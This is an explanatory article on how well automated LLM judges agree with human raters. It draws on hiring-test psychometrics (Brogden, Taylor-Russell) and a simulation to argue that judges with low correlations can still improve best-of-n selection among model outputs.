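# Validating automated judges against human raters: how low correlations can still improve selection among model outputs

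## What it means to validate an automated judge against human raters

An automated judge is a program, usually a large language model, that scores another model's output or picks the better of two outputs. Developers use such judges to grade chatbot answers, summaries, research reports and clinical notes, mostly where no answer key exists and a person would otherwise have to read everything. To show that a judge can replace that person, developers usually have human raters and the judge score the same outputs, then calculate the correlation, which measures how closely the two sets of scores move together.

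The main argument for automated judges is cost. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 medical studies and describes expert annotation as the gold standard, but slow and expensive. Older automatic metrics count the words that an output shares with a reference text. They are cheap, but a summary can share most of its words with a good one and still get the diagnosis wrong.

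The use of language models as judges has grown quickly. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 conference papers on text generation. Fewer than 1% of those published before 2023 used a language model as a judge, compared with 46% in 2025, when 43% used human evaluation. Validation has not kept up, since only 254 of the 679 papers that used a judge explicitly compared it with human ratings.

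### How a validation study runs

Researchers start with a sample of a few dozen to a few thousand outputs. Human raters score each output against a written rubric, and if several people rate the same output, the researchers usually average their scores. The judge then scores the same outputs, ideally on the same rubric and always without access to the human scores. The correlation between the two sets of scores summarises how well they match.

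A small validation can be simple. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) had human raters score the first 100 outputs from a question-answering task using the judge's rubric. Their scores correlated with the judge's at 0.884 for factuality and 0.861 for fluency. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, took more care over their raters, recruiting 16 practising managers to rate AI-written advice on ten business scenarios. The managers scored the advice on four criteria from 1 to 5, which gave 40 average human scores to compare with the judge's 40.

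### Pearson's r, worked through

The correlation in most of these studies is Pearson's r, a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Write h for the human score of an output, j for the judge's score, and put a bar over each for its average. Then

$$r = \frac{\sum (h_i - \bar{h})(j_i - \bar{j})}{\sqrt{\sum (h_i - \bar{h})^2 \, \sum (j_i - \bar{j})^2}}$$

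The numerator grows when the judge gives above-average scores to outputs that people also score above average. Dividing by the denominator keeps the result between -1 and 1.

Take four outputs to the same prompt:

| Output | Human score | Judge score | Judge score plus 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 25 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 23 |
| C | 6 | 8 | 28 |
| D | 8 | 6 | 26 |

The human average is 5, so the human deviations are -3, -1, 1 and 3. The judge's average is 5.5, and its deviations are -0.5, -2.5, 2.5 and 0.5. Multiplying each human deviation by the matching judge deviation gives 1.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5, which sum to 8. The squared deviations sum to 20 for the humans and 13 for the judge. So r is 8 divided by the square root of 20 × 13, or about 0.50.

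Suppose someone uses this judge to choose one output. The judge scores C highest, and people rate C at 6. A random choice would average 5, and the best choice, D, would get 8, so the judge has gained 1 point out of a possible 3. The judge's recovery is its gain over random choice divided by the gain from perfect choice, which here is one third. Recovery need not equal r in a single set of four outputs, where swapping one pair changes both numbers a lot.

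The last column of the table shows that r does not measure calibration (whether an 8 from the judge means what an 8 means to a person) or exact agreement. Adding 20 points to every judge score also raises the judge's average by 20, so each score's deviation from the average stays the same. The correlation is still 0.50 and the judge still picks C, but the average gap between judge and human grows from 2 points to 20.5. Multiplying all the judge's scores by the same positive number would also leave r unchanged. *Reliability Associated with the Measurement of Continuous Variables in Veterinary Medicine* makes the more general point that two measuring methods can correlate highly without being interchangeable.

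In the managers' study, the correlation between the judge's scores and the managers' looks respectably high (r = 0.729), yet the judge's average score was 3.53 and the managers' was 4.58. The judge came within one point of the human average on only 57.5% of the 40 items. Someone who took its scores at face value would think the advice a good deal worse than managers do, but the judge's general harshness wouldn't affect how it ranked the pieces of advice.

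The correlation also depends on the outputs in the sample, so the same judge can have a different correlation on another set. On one of the four criteria, how actionable the advice was, both the judge and the managers gave nearly everything high marks. The rank correlation there was 0.530, compared with 0.915 for the quality of the justification. Ozturk Birim and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the narrow range of scores. When outputs differ little in quality, small disagreements between the judge and the managers have a large effect on the correlation. Both figures are also rough, since each criterion had only ten scenarios.

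### Other measures of agreement

Spearman's correlation is Pearson's r computed on ranks instead of scores. In the four-output example, it is 0.60. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that the judge and humans put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The example has six pairs, four in the same order and two reversed, so tau is 0.33. *Correlation analysis in clinical and experimental studies* explains that a tau of 0.60 means that 80% of pairs agree and 20% disagree. Some researchers report only the share of pairs in the same order, which they call pairwise agreement. All three measures depend only on order, so adding 20 points to every judge score does not change them.

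When raters assign categories, such as yes or no, Cohen's kappa measures how often they give the same label beyond what chance would produce. If P is the observed rate of agreement and C the rate expected by chance, kappa is (P - C) / (1 - C). For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators and a judge labelled whether chatbot responses contained particular violations. Judge and annotators gave the same label 86.7% of the time, but kappa was only 0.71, because raters who said yes and no as often as these did would have matched on roughly 54% of responses by chance. Kappa among the human annotators was only slightly higher, at 0.76.

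A constant offset can lower kappa but does not change r. In the example above, the judge's score never matches the human score, so kappa, with each score treated as a category, is slightly negative even though r is 0.50. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical judge that scores everything 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1, and they put its correlation at 0.95 and its kappa at 0.45. They conclude that correlation alone is not enough to validate a judge, which is right if the user needs the scores themselves to be correct.

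### What recent studies find, and what they ask for

In the healthcare review, 13 studies reported a correlation between a judge and human experts. The values ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. Ten were Pearson correlations and three were Spearman, so the median mixes two measures. The low values came mostly from open-ended counselling and from clinical texts scored on several criteria at once. The highest came from one part of a rubric for psychosocial safety.

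That median may overstate how well judges do in typical practice. Yang and colleagues found 179 papers that used both a judge and human raters but reported no comparison between them. In about three quarters of those, the researchers had measured at least one criterion both ways, so they could have compared the two. Where papers did report results, the median correlation for specific criteria such as fluency and coherence was around 0.4 or lower, though judges did better on overall quality.

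Han and colleagues required a judge's correlation with human scores to be at least 0.80. They tested 54 language models as judges on 1,994 question-answering outputs, each scored by three human annotators, and 36 models met the requirement. One of them, a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters, scored exactly 0.800. Twenty-seven of the 36 then passed a second test based on kappa. The 0.80 cutoff comes from a verbal scale on which 0.80 and above is "very strong", 0.60 to 0.79 "strong", 0.30 to 0.59 "moderate" and 0.10 to 0.29 "weak", not from any estimate of how much worse a user's results would be with a judge at 0.75.

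Verbal scales of this kind vary by field. A correlation of 0.35 is "moderate" in *Judge's Verdict*, "fair" on the medical scale in *Raiders of the Lost Correlation* (where anything under 0.3 is "poor"), and "weak" in *Hydrochemistry and environmental isotope signatures (δ18O and δ2H)*, a study of groundwater in Nigeria. These labels don't refer to any decision that someone has to make with the scores, so it is hard to see how they could settle whether a judge is good enough.

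A fixed threshold also doesn't account for how well people agree with each other. Xie, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *DR³-Eval*, built a benchmark for AI agents that write research reports and validated its automated scoring against experts. NJU-LINK's *DR³-Eval* project page reports a Pearson correlation of 0.78 and pairwise agreement of 89% between the judge and the experts, compared with 0.83 and 91% among the experts themselves. This judge fails the 0.80 rule, though it agrees with the experts almost as well as they agree with each other. Noise in the human ratings limits how high any judge can score, and *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) treats agreement among humans as the practical ceiling.

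The sample size in *DR³-Eval* is unclear. The appendix describes 30 samples with two experts each, while the main text describes 50 reports and four experts. By the standard approximation, a correlation of 0.78 has a 95% interval from about 0.58 to 0.89 on 30 outputs, and from about 0.64 to 0.87 on 50. Both intervals include the 0.80 threshold, so a validation of this size cannot reliably distinguish a judge that passes from one that fails.

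Statistical significance is weak evidence that a judge is reliable, because the p-value only tests whether the true correlation is zero. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* cites tiny p-values as evidence that its judge is reliable, but a correlation of 0.30 on the same 100 outputs would also be significant, with a p-value of about 0.002. The study's real evidence is its high correlations, 0.884 and 0.861.

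### Three uses of a judge

How good a judge has to be depends on what it is used for. One use is to rely on a single score or verdict. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, a judge marks each answer right or wrong, and its marks matched human labels on 92.67% of 300 answers. The judge therefore disagreed with the human label on about one answer in fourteen. That may or may not be tolerable, but the agreement rate directly measures how reliable a single verdict is.

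For graded scores, even a fairly high r leaves large errors in predicting individual human ratings. If the human score of one output is predicted from the judge's score using the best straight line, the typical error is √(1 - r²) times the standard deviation (SD) of the human scores, meaning their typical distance from their own average. At r = 0.3 the error is 0.95 SD, hardly better than the 1 SD error from guessing the average every time. Even at r = 0.8 it is 0.6 SD. If individual scores matter, it makes sense to require a high correlation, and calibration has to be checked as well.

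A second use is choosing among outputs. In best-of-n selection, a model generates n outputs to one prompt and the user keeps the one that the judge scores highest, as in the four-output example above. A constant offset in the judge's scores cannot change the choice. Neither can a mistake about which of two bad outputs is worse, as long as neither gets the highest score. Confusing two outputs of nearly equal quality can change the choice, but it barely affects the quality of the output chosen. Selection depends on how the judge orders outputs to the *same* prompt, which a correlation pooled over many prompts can misrepresent.

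The third use is comparing whole systems by their average scores or their ranking. Errors on single outputs can cancel in an average, so a judge that is unreliable on any one output may still rank systems well. *DR-Arena* (Gao, 2026) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.94 between an automated ranking of six research agents and a leaderboard built from human preferences. With six systems and no ties, this means the two rankings differ only by one swap between neighbours. That is a good result for ranking those six agents, but it doesn't show whether the same method could pick the better of two reports by one agent. Averaging also does not remove a bias that favours one system. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, the judge scored outputs from GPT models 0.33 points above the human average and outputs from Claude models 0.16 points above it, which more than doubled the GPT models' lead.

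Most validation studies report a single correlation and leave the reader to decide which of these uses it supports. When the correlation is low, it is unclear how much the judge can help choose among outputs. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports correlations of 0.275 and 0.340 with human ratings for two small language models that run on local hardware. The 0.80 rule would reject both, which seems correct if the goal is to trust a single score. But under simple assumptions, selecting with a judge whose correlation is r achieves a fraction r of the gain from perfect selection, so these two might achieve about 28% and 34% of it. The actual gain depends on how well those assumptions hold.

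## Hiring tests: how a correlation of 0.3 came to be seen as useful

Psychologists who studied hiring tests faced this problem decades before automated judges existed. An employer tests applicants, hires some of them and later measures how well they do the job. Psychologists call the correlation between test scores and job performance the validity coefficient. The test corresponds to the judge, the applicants to the outputs, and job performance to the human scores.

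Many studies reported the correlation and little else, as many still do. In a US Navy report, *The Application of Decision Theory and Scaling Methods to Selection Test Evaluation*, Curtis (1967) examined 32 abstracts of validation results published in the journal *Personnel Psychology* in 1959. The only numerical measures of a test's value they gave were correlations, called validity coefficients. Judgments of a test's value therefore depended heavily on how people interpreted the correlation, and the usual interpretations made 0.3 look almost worthless.

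### Variance explained and forecasting efficiency

One way to interpret r is to square it. If an employer predicts everyone's performance from their test scores using the best-fitting straight line, r² is the share of the variance in performance (the SD squared) that the predictions account for. At r = 0.3, that share is 9%.

An older reading takes the typical prediction error, √(1 - r²) SD, and measures how far it falls below the 1 SD error from guessing the average:

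$$E = 1 - \sqrt{1 - r^2}$$

Psychologists called E the index of forecasting efficiency. At r = 0.3 it is 0.046, which means the error falls by under 5%. Even at r = 0.5 the error falls by only 13%, and halving it takes a correlation of 0.87. Piaget-Rossel and Rousson (2024) trace the index's history in *On Correlation and Prediction Interval Reduction* and quote a 1928 textbook by Clark Hull, who remarked on how small the efficiencies were for correlations below 0.5. Curtis observed that anyone who relied on E or r² would want a correlation of about 0.5 before calling a test substantially beneficial.

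The arithmetic is correct, but it describes how precisely a test predicts one person's performance. An employer with more applicants than jobs mainly needs to know whether the people hired with the test will do better than those hired without it.

### Counting successes

H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell took up that question in 1939. They asked what share of the people selected would turn out to be satisfactory, and published tables of the answer. Besides r, the tables need two numbers. The base rate is the share of all applicants who would be satisfactory if hired. The selection ratio is the share of applicants whom the employer accepts. If x is the test score needed for acceptance and y is the lowest satisfactory level of performance, the tables give

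$$P(\text{performance} \geq y \mid \text{test score} \geq x)$$

on the assumption that test scores and performance follow a joint normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve.

Suppose 1,000 people apply and half of them would be satisfactory. An employer who hires 500 at random gets about 250 satisfactory employees. With a test that correlates 0.3 with performance, the top 500 scorers include about 300, a success rate of 60%. If the employer needs only 100 people, random hiring gives about 50 satisfactory employees and the test gives about 71. The correlation is the same in both cases, but the test raises the success rate by about 21 percentage points when the employer hires 100 people, compared with 10 points when the employer hires 500.

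A test's usefulness also depends on the base rate, the share of applicants who would be satisfactory. If the base rate is 10%, accepting the top half on the same test raises the success rate to 14%, and if it is 90%, the success rate rises to 94%. The gain is four percentage points in both cases, but in the second it reduces the share of bad hires from 10% to 6%, eliminating four in ten of them.

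These are averages over many rounds of hiring, and a small group can do much better or worse. *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, a guide to software for these calculations, treats the number of successes in a small group as varying by chance around the expected number. By that method, an employer who hires ten people with an expected success rate of 71% has about a 13% chance that five or fewer will be satisfactory.

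### Brogden's result

Taylor and Russell showed that a weak test can be useful, but how useful depends on the base rate and selection ratio. In 1946 the psychologist Hubert Brogden found a simpler way to interpret r. He complained that the error-based indices were "not directly pertinent to the primary concern of prediction". He restated his result and the conditions under which it holds in *A New Coefficient* (Brogden, 1949).

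What he called a test's selective efficiency is its recovery, with gains measured by the average performance of the people selected. In symbols,

$$S = \frac{M_{\text{test}} - M}{M_{\text{best}} - M}$$

where M is the average performance of all applicants, M<sub>test</sub> the average among those the test selects, and M<sub>best</sub> the average among an equal number of the best performers.

In the proof, test scores and performance are measured in SDs from their averages. By the first condition, average performance rises in a straight line with test score, so people who score x SD above average on the test perform, on average, r times x SD above average. If the selected group averages m SD above the mean on the test, its average performance must therefore be r times m SD above the mean.

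The second condition is that test scores and performance have distributions of the same shape, which doesn't have to be normal. Then the top tenth of performers average m above the mean in performance, just as the top tenth of scorers do in test scores. Selecting with a perfect test would gain m, and selecting with the actual test gains r times m, so S equals r. The same holds for any other selection ratio.

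A test with r = 0.3 therefore achieves 30% of the gain from perfect selection, even though it cuts prediction error by less than 5%. On Brogden's reading, raising r from 0.05 to 0.10 improves selection as much as raising it from 0.90 to 0.95, but Curtis calculated that the second increase counts about 30 times as much by the index of forecasting efficiency.

Piaget-Rossel and Rousson think Brogden's complaint was unjustified, and they recommend the old index as a reminder of how hard individual prediction is. Their example uses Karl Pearson's data on the heights of 1,078 fathers and sons, which correlate at 0.50. For a father of 160 cm, the 95% prediction interval for his son's height runs from 156 to 181 cm. For a father of 180 cm, it runs from 167 to 191 cm, so the two intervals overlap for most of their length. Yet by Brogden's reasoning, the sons of the tallest tenth of fathers should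 average about 6 cm taller than sons in general. Piaget-Rossel and Rousson are right that a father's height is a poor guide to one son's height, but it is still a good way to pick a tall group, and the old index doesn't measure how well it does that.

### How large the gain is

Brogden's result gives the gain as a share of what is possible. To get its actual size, an employer can use the equation behind another set of tables, by Naylor and Shine. O'Reilly's *The Naylor-Shine Table for Determining the Increase in Mean Criterion Score* defines its terms. If test scores are normal and the employer hires from the top down, the average performance of the people hired, in SDs above the applicant average, is

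$$\text{mean gain} = r \times \frac{\lambda}{\varphi}$$

where φ is the selection ratio and λ is the height of the standard normal curve at the cutoff score. For the top tenth, λ is 0.1755 and φ is 0.1, so the people hired average 1.75 SD above the mean on the test. At r = 0.3 their performance averages 0.53 SD above the mean. For the top half the gain is 0.24 SD. The bottom half falls equally far below the mean, so the two halves differ by about 0.48 SD.

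The table below sets these gains beside the Taylor-Russell success rates, for r = 0.3 and a base rate of 50%.

| Applicants accepted | Satisfactory among them | Mean gain | Mean gain with a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74% | 0.62 SD | 2.06 SD |
| 10% | 71% | 0.53 SD | 1.75 SD |
| 20% | 67% | 0.42 SD | 1.40 SD |
| 50% | 60% | 0.24 SD | 0.80 SD |
| 80% | 54% | 0.10 SD | 0.35 SD |

The mean gain is 30% of the perfect test's gain in every row, but the success rate doesn't follow this rule. When the employer accepts half the applicants, a perfect test would raise the success rate from 50% to 100%, and this test raises it to 60%, a fifth of the possible gain. When the employer accepts a tenth, the test achieves 42% of the possible gain. Someone just below the satisfactory level counts as a complete failure, which hurts the test when the cutoff falls in the crowded middle. Also, once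 everyone a perfect test selects is satisfactory, finding outstanding people doesn't raise its success rate further. Brogden's rule is about average quality, so it doesn't apply directly to someone who only cares whether each output passes.

Whether a gain of 0.53 SD is worth having depends on the job. Cabrera and Raju, in *Utility Analysis*, describe a model that multiplies the mean gain by the number of people hired and by the money value of one SD of performance, then subtracts the cost of testing every applicant. In one of their comparisons, where an employer accepts 40% of applicants, a test with r = 0.25 is worth 7,243 per hire if one SD of performance is worth 30,000. A test with r = 0.65 is worth only 3,139 per hire if one SD is worth 5,000.

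Cascio and Aguinis (2005), in *Test Development and Use*, say experts have argued that validity coefficients of 0.30 or higher should be taken seriously. They add that a smaller coefficient can still be very useful if testing is cheap and there are many applicants. Both conditions usually hold for automated judges, since generating and scoring another output costs little. But a cutoff of 0.30 has the same weakness as the 0.80 that Han and colleagues required of judges, because under Brogden's conditions the gain rises steadily with r and doesn't jump at either value.

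### When the conditions fail

Cabrera and Raju cite work by Hunter and Schmidt that provides some data supporting the condition that performance rises in a straight line with test scores. Brogden's result doesn't require normality, but the Taylor-Russell and Naylor-Shine calculations do, and the software guide recommends that users with skewed data also try other distributions.

Matching shapes may be the harder condition to meet. Allred (1991), in *Alternatives to the Validity Coefficient for Reporting the Test-Criterion Relationship*, constructed two sets of data on 1,000 people, each with r = 0.65. In the first set, high scorers all perform well, while low scorers perform at every level. In the second, low scorers perform more alike and high scorers vary widely. An employer who hired the top scorers would have far fewer failures in the first set.

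A simplified version of her example shows how this affects Brogden's rule. Test scores are spread evenly from 0 to 50. In the first case, each person's performance is equally likely to fall anywhere between their test score and 50, and in the second, anywhere between 0 and their test score. In both cases, average performance rises linearly with test score, the correlation is 0.65, and the top tenth of scorers perform 11.25 points above the mean. But selecting the top tenth with a perfect test would gain only about 12 points in the first case, where most people already perform well, and more than 23 in the second. The actual test therefore recovers 93% of the possible gain in the first case and 48% in the second.

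Brogden also worried about the units used to measure performance, because an average gain means little unless a one-point improvement is worth the same everywhere on the scale. He thought counts of objects produced met this requirement, but he expected that researchers would probably never be able to tell whether ratings did. Most validations of automated judges rely on ratings, and it isn't obvious that moving an answer from 2 to 3 on a five-point scale is worth as much as moving it from 4 to 5.

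If the straight-line or shape condition fails, an employer can calculate S directly from the data. In Brogden's worked example, 51 people have an average performance of 4. The 12 selected by a pass-fail test average 4.91, and the 12 best performers average 6.02. Selecting by the test raised the average by 0.91 out of a possible 2.02, so S is 0.45. Anyone who has human scores for several outputs per prompt can calculate S for a judge the same way, without relying on r.

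### Range restriction

A narrow range of scores lowered one of the correlations in the managers' study, and hiring tests have the same problem. Employers usually have performance data only for the people they hired, and if they hired high scorers, those people have similar test scores. This is called range restriction, and it makes r smaller than it would be among all applicants.

*Direct Selection* illustrates it with two American college admissions tests, the SAT and the ACT. Scores on the two correlate at 0.66 in the full data. Among people who scored above 1,200 on the SAT, the correlation is only 0.43, although the tests are the same. If u is the SD of SAT scores in the restricted group divided by their SD in the full group, the corrected correlation is

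$$r_c = \frac{r}{u\sqrt{1 + r^2\left(\frac{1}{u^2} - 1\right)}}$$

Here u is 0.51 and r is 0.43, so the formula gives 0.68, close to the true 0.66. The formula goes back to Karl Pearson in 1903. It assumes a straight-line relation and the same scatter around the line at every score.

The correction makes sense for employers because they choose from the whole pool of applicants. With an automated judge, validation can overstate the relevant correlation if a developer tests the judge on a mixture of excellent and terrible outputs, then uses it to choose among several similar answers from one model. Applying the formula in reverse reduces a correlation of 0.30 in the full mixture to about 0.16 among outputs whose judge scores have half the standard deviation.

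### The 2024 dispute over squaring r

The habit of squaring correlations continued after Brogden's argument. In *Selection Tests Work Better than We Think They Do, and Have for Years*, Foster, Steel and colleagues (2024) proposed keeping the square but adjusting it for noise in supervisors' ratings. They estimated that only about a quarter of the variance in job performance ratings reflects the person being rated. A test can't predict the rest, so they would square r and multiply by four. For cognitive ability tests in complex jobs, an observed correlation of 0.32 explains about 10% of all the variance in ratings but, by that method, about 40% of the variance a test could explain.

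Oh and Le (2024), in *Operational validity/correlation coefficients are still valid for evaluating selection procedure effectiveness*, agree that hiring tests work better than people think, but they object to the proposed measure, four times the squared correlation, because squaring exaggerates differences between tests. A correlation of 0.40 is twice 0.20, but the measure gives 64% and 16%, a fourfold difference. At 0.60 it gives 144%, which is impossible for a share of variance. They also point out that multiplying by four has the same effect as applying a standard correction for unreliable ratings before squaring. The correction divides r by the square root of the ratings' reliability, so with a reliability of 0.25, an r of 0.30 becomes 0.60, and squaring that gives the same 36% as the proposed measure. Several meta-analyses put the reliability of performance ratings between 0.50 and 0.60,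 which would make the multiplier two at most.

Oh and Le's main reason for keeping r is Brogden's: if testing costs nothing, a test's value is proportional to its correlation. That seems right for selection, wherever his conditions roughly hold. An employer who replaces a test at 0.20 with one at 0.40 can expect twice the gain in average performance, and squaring would suggest four times. (Squaring is appropriate for a different use of automated judges, estimating how many human ratings a judge can save.)

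Oh and Le's preferred figure is more debatable. They want employers to use correlations corrected for both rating noise and range restriction. One analysis they defend corrects an observed correlation of 0.23 between general mental ability and performance to 0.88 for some highly complex jobs. Foster and colleagues call this kind of result unrealistically high. Oh and Le reply that critics have not shown that the estimates behind it are wrong. Even so, when a correction nearly quadruples a correlation, most of the result comes from the assumed reliability and range, and an error in either could change it substantially.

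## A simulated judge whose correlation is set in advance

By Brogden's reasoning, a judge whose scores have correlation r with true quality should capture a fraction r of the gain from perfect selection, provided his conditions hold. This is hard to check with a real judge because we can observe only people's ratings of an output, not its true quality. In a simulation, we can assign each output a true quality and set the judge's correlation with it. We can then let the judge select outputs and check their true quality directly.

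### How the simulation works

For each output, the program draws a true quality Y from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and SD 1. It draws a second number Z from the same distribution, independently of Y, to serve as noise. The judge's score S is a mixture of the two:

$$S = \rho Y + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z$$

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation set for the judge. The weights give S a variance of ρ² + (1 − ρ²) = 1, the same as Y. Because Z is independent of Y, the average product of S and Y is ρ. This average is their correlation, since both variables have mean 0 and SD 1.

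At ρ = 0.3 the weight on quality is 0.3 and the weight on noise is 0.95, so noise dominates the score. One trial with four outputs might look like this:

| Output | Quality Y | Noise Z | Judge's score S |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | -0.5 | -0.12 |
| B | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.17 |
| C | -0.3 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| D | -1.0 | 0.9 | 0.56 |

The judge picks B, which is a bit better than average, and gives the lowest score of all to A, the best output. The program records 0.4, the quality of B, and starts again with four new outputs. In pseudocode:

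```
for each rho in 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7:
    for each n in 2, 4, 10, 100:
        total = 0
        repeat 100,000 times:
            Y = n random draws from a standard normal
            Z = n random draws from a standard normal
            S = rho * Y + sqrt(1 - rho^2) * Z
            k = position of the largest value in S
            total = total + Y[k]
        print rho, n, total / 100,000
```

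A random pick would average 0, so the printed number is the judge's gain over random choice, in standard deviations (SD) of quality. With 100,000 trials, it is typically within about 0.003 SD of the exact answer.

All n outputs in a trial are candidates for the same prompt, so ρ is the judge's correlation among outputs to one prompt, not a correlation pooled across prompts.

### Why the gain is ρ times the expected maximum

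The exact answer doesn't require a computer. Y and S are jointly normal, so the equation can also run in the other direction:

$$Y = \rho S + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,W$$

where W is another standard normal variable, this time independent of S. W is the part of an output's quality that leaves no trace in the judge's score. Picking the output with the highest score means picking a large S, but it has no effect on W, which still averages 0 among the picks. What remains is

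$$E[Y_{\text{pick}}] = \rho \times E[\max(S_1, \dots, S_n)] = \rho\, m_n$$

where m<sub>n</sub> is the expected value of the largest of n standard normal draws. A perfect judge would gain m<sub>n</sub>, so the recovery is ρ, as in Brogden's proof. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, sets up the same simulated judge and reaches the same formula.

Pham (2020), in *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics*, credits the underlying result, which is old, to the statisticians David and Galambos. Their version covers every rank. The output that the judge ranks second has an expected quality of ρ times the expected second-largest draw, and the same rule applies to each lower rank. With ten outputs and ρ = 0.3, the judge's first choice averages 0.46 SD above the mean and its second choice 0.30 SD.

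A University of Washington table of these expected values puts m<sub>n</sub> at 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. For 100 draws, Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, gives an expected distance of 5.015 between the largest and the smallest. The normal curve is symmetric, so the expected maximum is half of that, 2.51. Multiplying by ρ fills in the table of gains, in SDs of quality:

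| Correlation ρ | Best of 2 | Best of 4 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 1.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 1.76 |
| 1 (perfect judge) | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.54 | 2.51 |

The size of 0.46 SD in points depends on how much the outputs differ. If the human scores of a model's answers to one prompt have an SD of 1.2 points on a ten-point scale, it is about 0.55 points. If the answers are nearly equal in quality, with an SD of 0.2, it is about 0.09 points, and a perfect judge wouldn't do much better.

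A weak judge can match a strong one if it has more outputs to choose from. At ρ = 0.7, choosing from four outputs gains 0.72 SD. At ρ = 0.3, choosing from about 75 gains the same amount, and choosing from 100 gains 0.75 SD. Generating more outputs may well be the better choice if each one costs a fraction of a cent to generate and score, while improving the judge from 0.3 to 0.7 would take months of work or a much more expensive model.

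Generating more outputs brings quickly diminishing returns, though. Pham notes that the expected maximum approaches √(2 ln n) for large n, which grows very slowly. Doubling the gain from best-of-4 takes about 31 outputs, and doubling it again takes roughly 30,000. Selecting from 100 outputs with a judge at ρ = 0.1 yields a smaller gain than selecting from two with a judge at ρ = 0.5.

### Choosing between two outputs

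Many judges compare two outputs directly, so it is useful to know how often a judge with a given ρ prefers the better one. Take the difference in quality between the two outputs and the difference in their scores. Both differences are normal, and their correlation is again ρ. The judge is right when they have the same sign. Meyer (2009), in *The Bivariate Normal Copula*, gives the chance that two such variables are both below average as 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/2π, a formula that Stieltjes already knew in 1889. They are both above average equally often, so the chance that the judge prefers the better output is

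$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

This probability is 53.2% at ρ = 0.1, 59.7% at 0.3, 66.7% at 0.5 and 74.7% at 0.7. East Carolina University's *CL*, a teaching note on effect sizes, applies the rule to another of Pearson's sets of father-son heights, with a correlation of 0.40. If Joe is taller than Sam, there is a 63% chance that Joe's son is taller than Sam's.

A judge that picks the better of two outputs 59.7% of the time has a recovery of 30%. If every wrong choice lost as much quality as every right choice gained, its recovery would be 19.4%, the difference between the 59.7% of pairs it gets right and the 40.3% it gets wrong. Its recovery is higher because its mistakes are concentrated on pairs that are close in quality, where a wrong choice loses little. The judge prefers the better output 51% of the time when the two differ by 0.1 SD in quality, 59% when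 they differ by 1 SD, and 75% when they differ by 3 SD. Pairwise accuracy counts all of these pairs equally, so under the normal model it makes a weak judge look less useful than it is.

The 19.4% is also this judge's Kendall's tau. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) shows that tau is pairwise accuracy on a different scale. For jointly normal variables, *On Rank Correlation Coefficients* (2025) lists formulas for converting ρ to the rank measures. A Pearson correlation of 0.30 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of 0.29 and a tau of 0.19, while a tau of 0.30 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of 0.45. Using a published tau as if it were a Pearson correlation in the gain table would therefore underestimate the judge by about a third.

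### The gain is only an average

At ρ = 0.3, the best of ten outputs averages 0.46 SD above the mean. Individual picks vary almost as much as outputs chosen at random. The David and Galambos result also gives the variance of the pick's quality:

$$\text{Var}(Y_{\text{pick}}) = 1 - \rho^2 + \rho^2\, \text{Var}(\max)$$

The largest of ten standard normal draws has a variance of about 0.34, so the selected output has a variance of 0.94 and an SD of 0.97. Selecting with this judge moves the bell curve 0.46 SD to the right and leaves it nearly as wide as before.

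As a result, about 32% of the simulated judge's picks are worse than the average output, compared with 50% under random choice. A perfect judge choosing from ten outputs would pick a worse-than-average one once in 1,024 trials. About 20% of the simulated judge's picks are in the best tenth of all outputs, twice the share under random choice.

Even when choosing from 100 outputs, this judge picks a below-average one 22% of the time. The judge at ρ = 0.7 choosing from four has about the same average gain and a similar rate of below-average picks, 20%.

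A judge with a correlation of 0.3 offers little protection to someone who asks a single question and depends on the answer. It is more reliable over many prompts because its errors average out. If someone uses it to choose one of ten outputs for each of 25 unrelated prompts, the chance that the 25 picks average worse than a typical output is about 1%.

### Two judges with the same correlation

The results so far assume that scores and quality are jointly normal. To see how much that assumption matters, we can keep quality normal and replace the judge with two crude ones. One gives a score of 0 to the worst tenth of outputs and 1 to all others. The other gives 1 to the best tenth and 0 to all others. When several outputs share the top score, each judge picks among them at random.

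Both judges correlate with quality at 0.585. If ρ determined the gain, each would gain 0.585 × 1.54 = 0.90 SD from ten outputs.

The judge that flags the worst tenth gains just under 0.20 SD, because it picks at random from the unflagged outputs, which average 0.195 SD above the mean. The judge that flags the best tenth gains about 1.08 SD. With ten outputs, there is a 65% chance that at least one is in the best tenth, and then the judge's pick averages 1.75 SD above the mean. In the other 35% of trials, it picks at random from outputs that average 0.195 SD below the mean. A perfect judge would gain 1.54 SD, so the two judges achieve 13% and 70% of the possible gain.

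| Outputs per prompt | Flags the worst tenth | Flags the best tenth | Normal model, ρ = 0.585 | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 1.08 | 0.90 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 1.75 | 1.47 | 2.51 |

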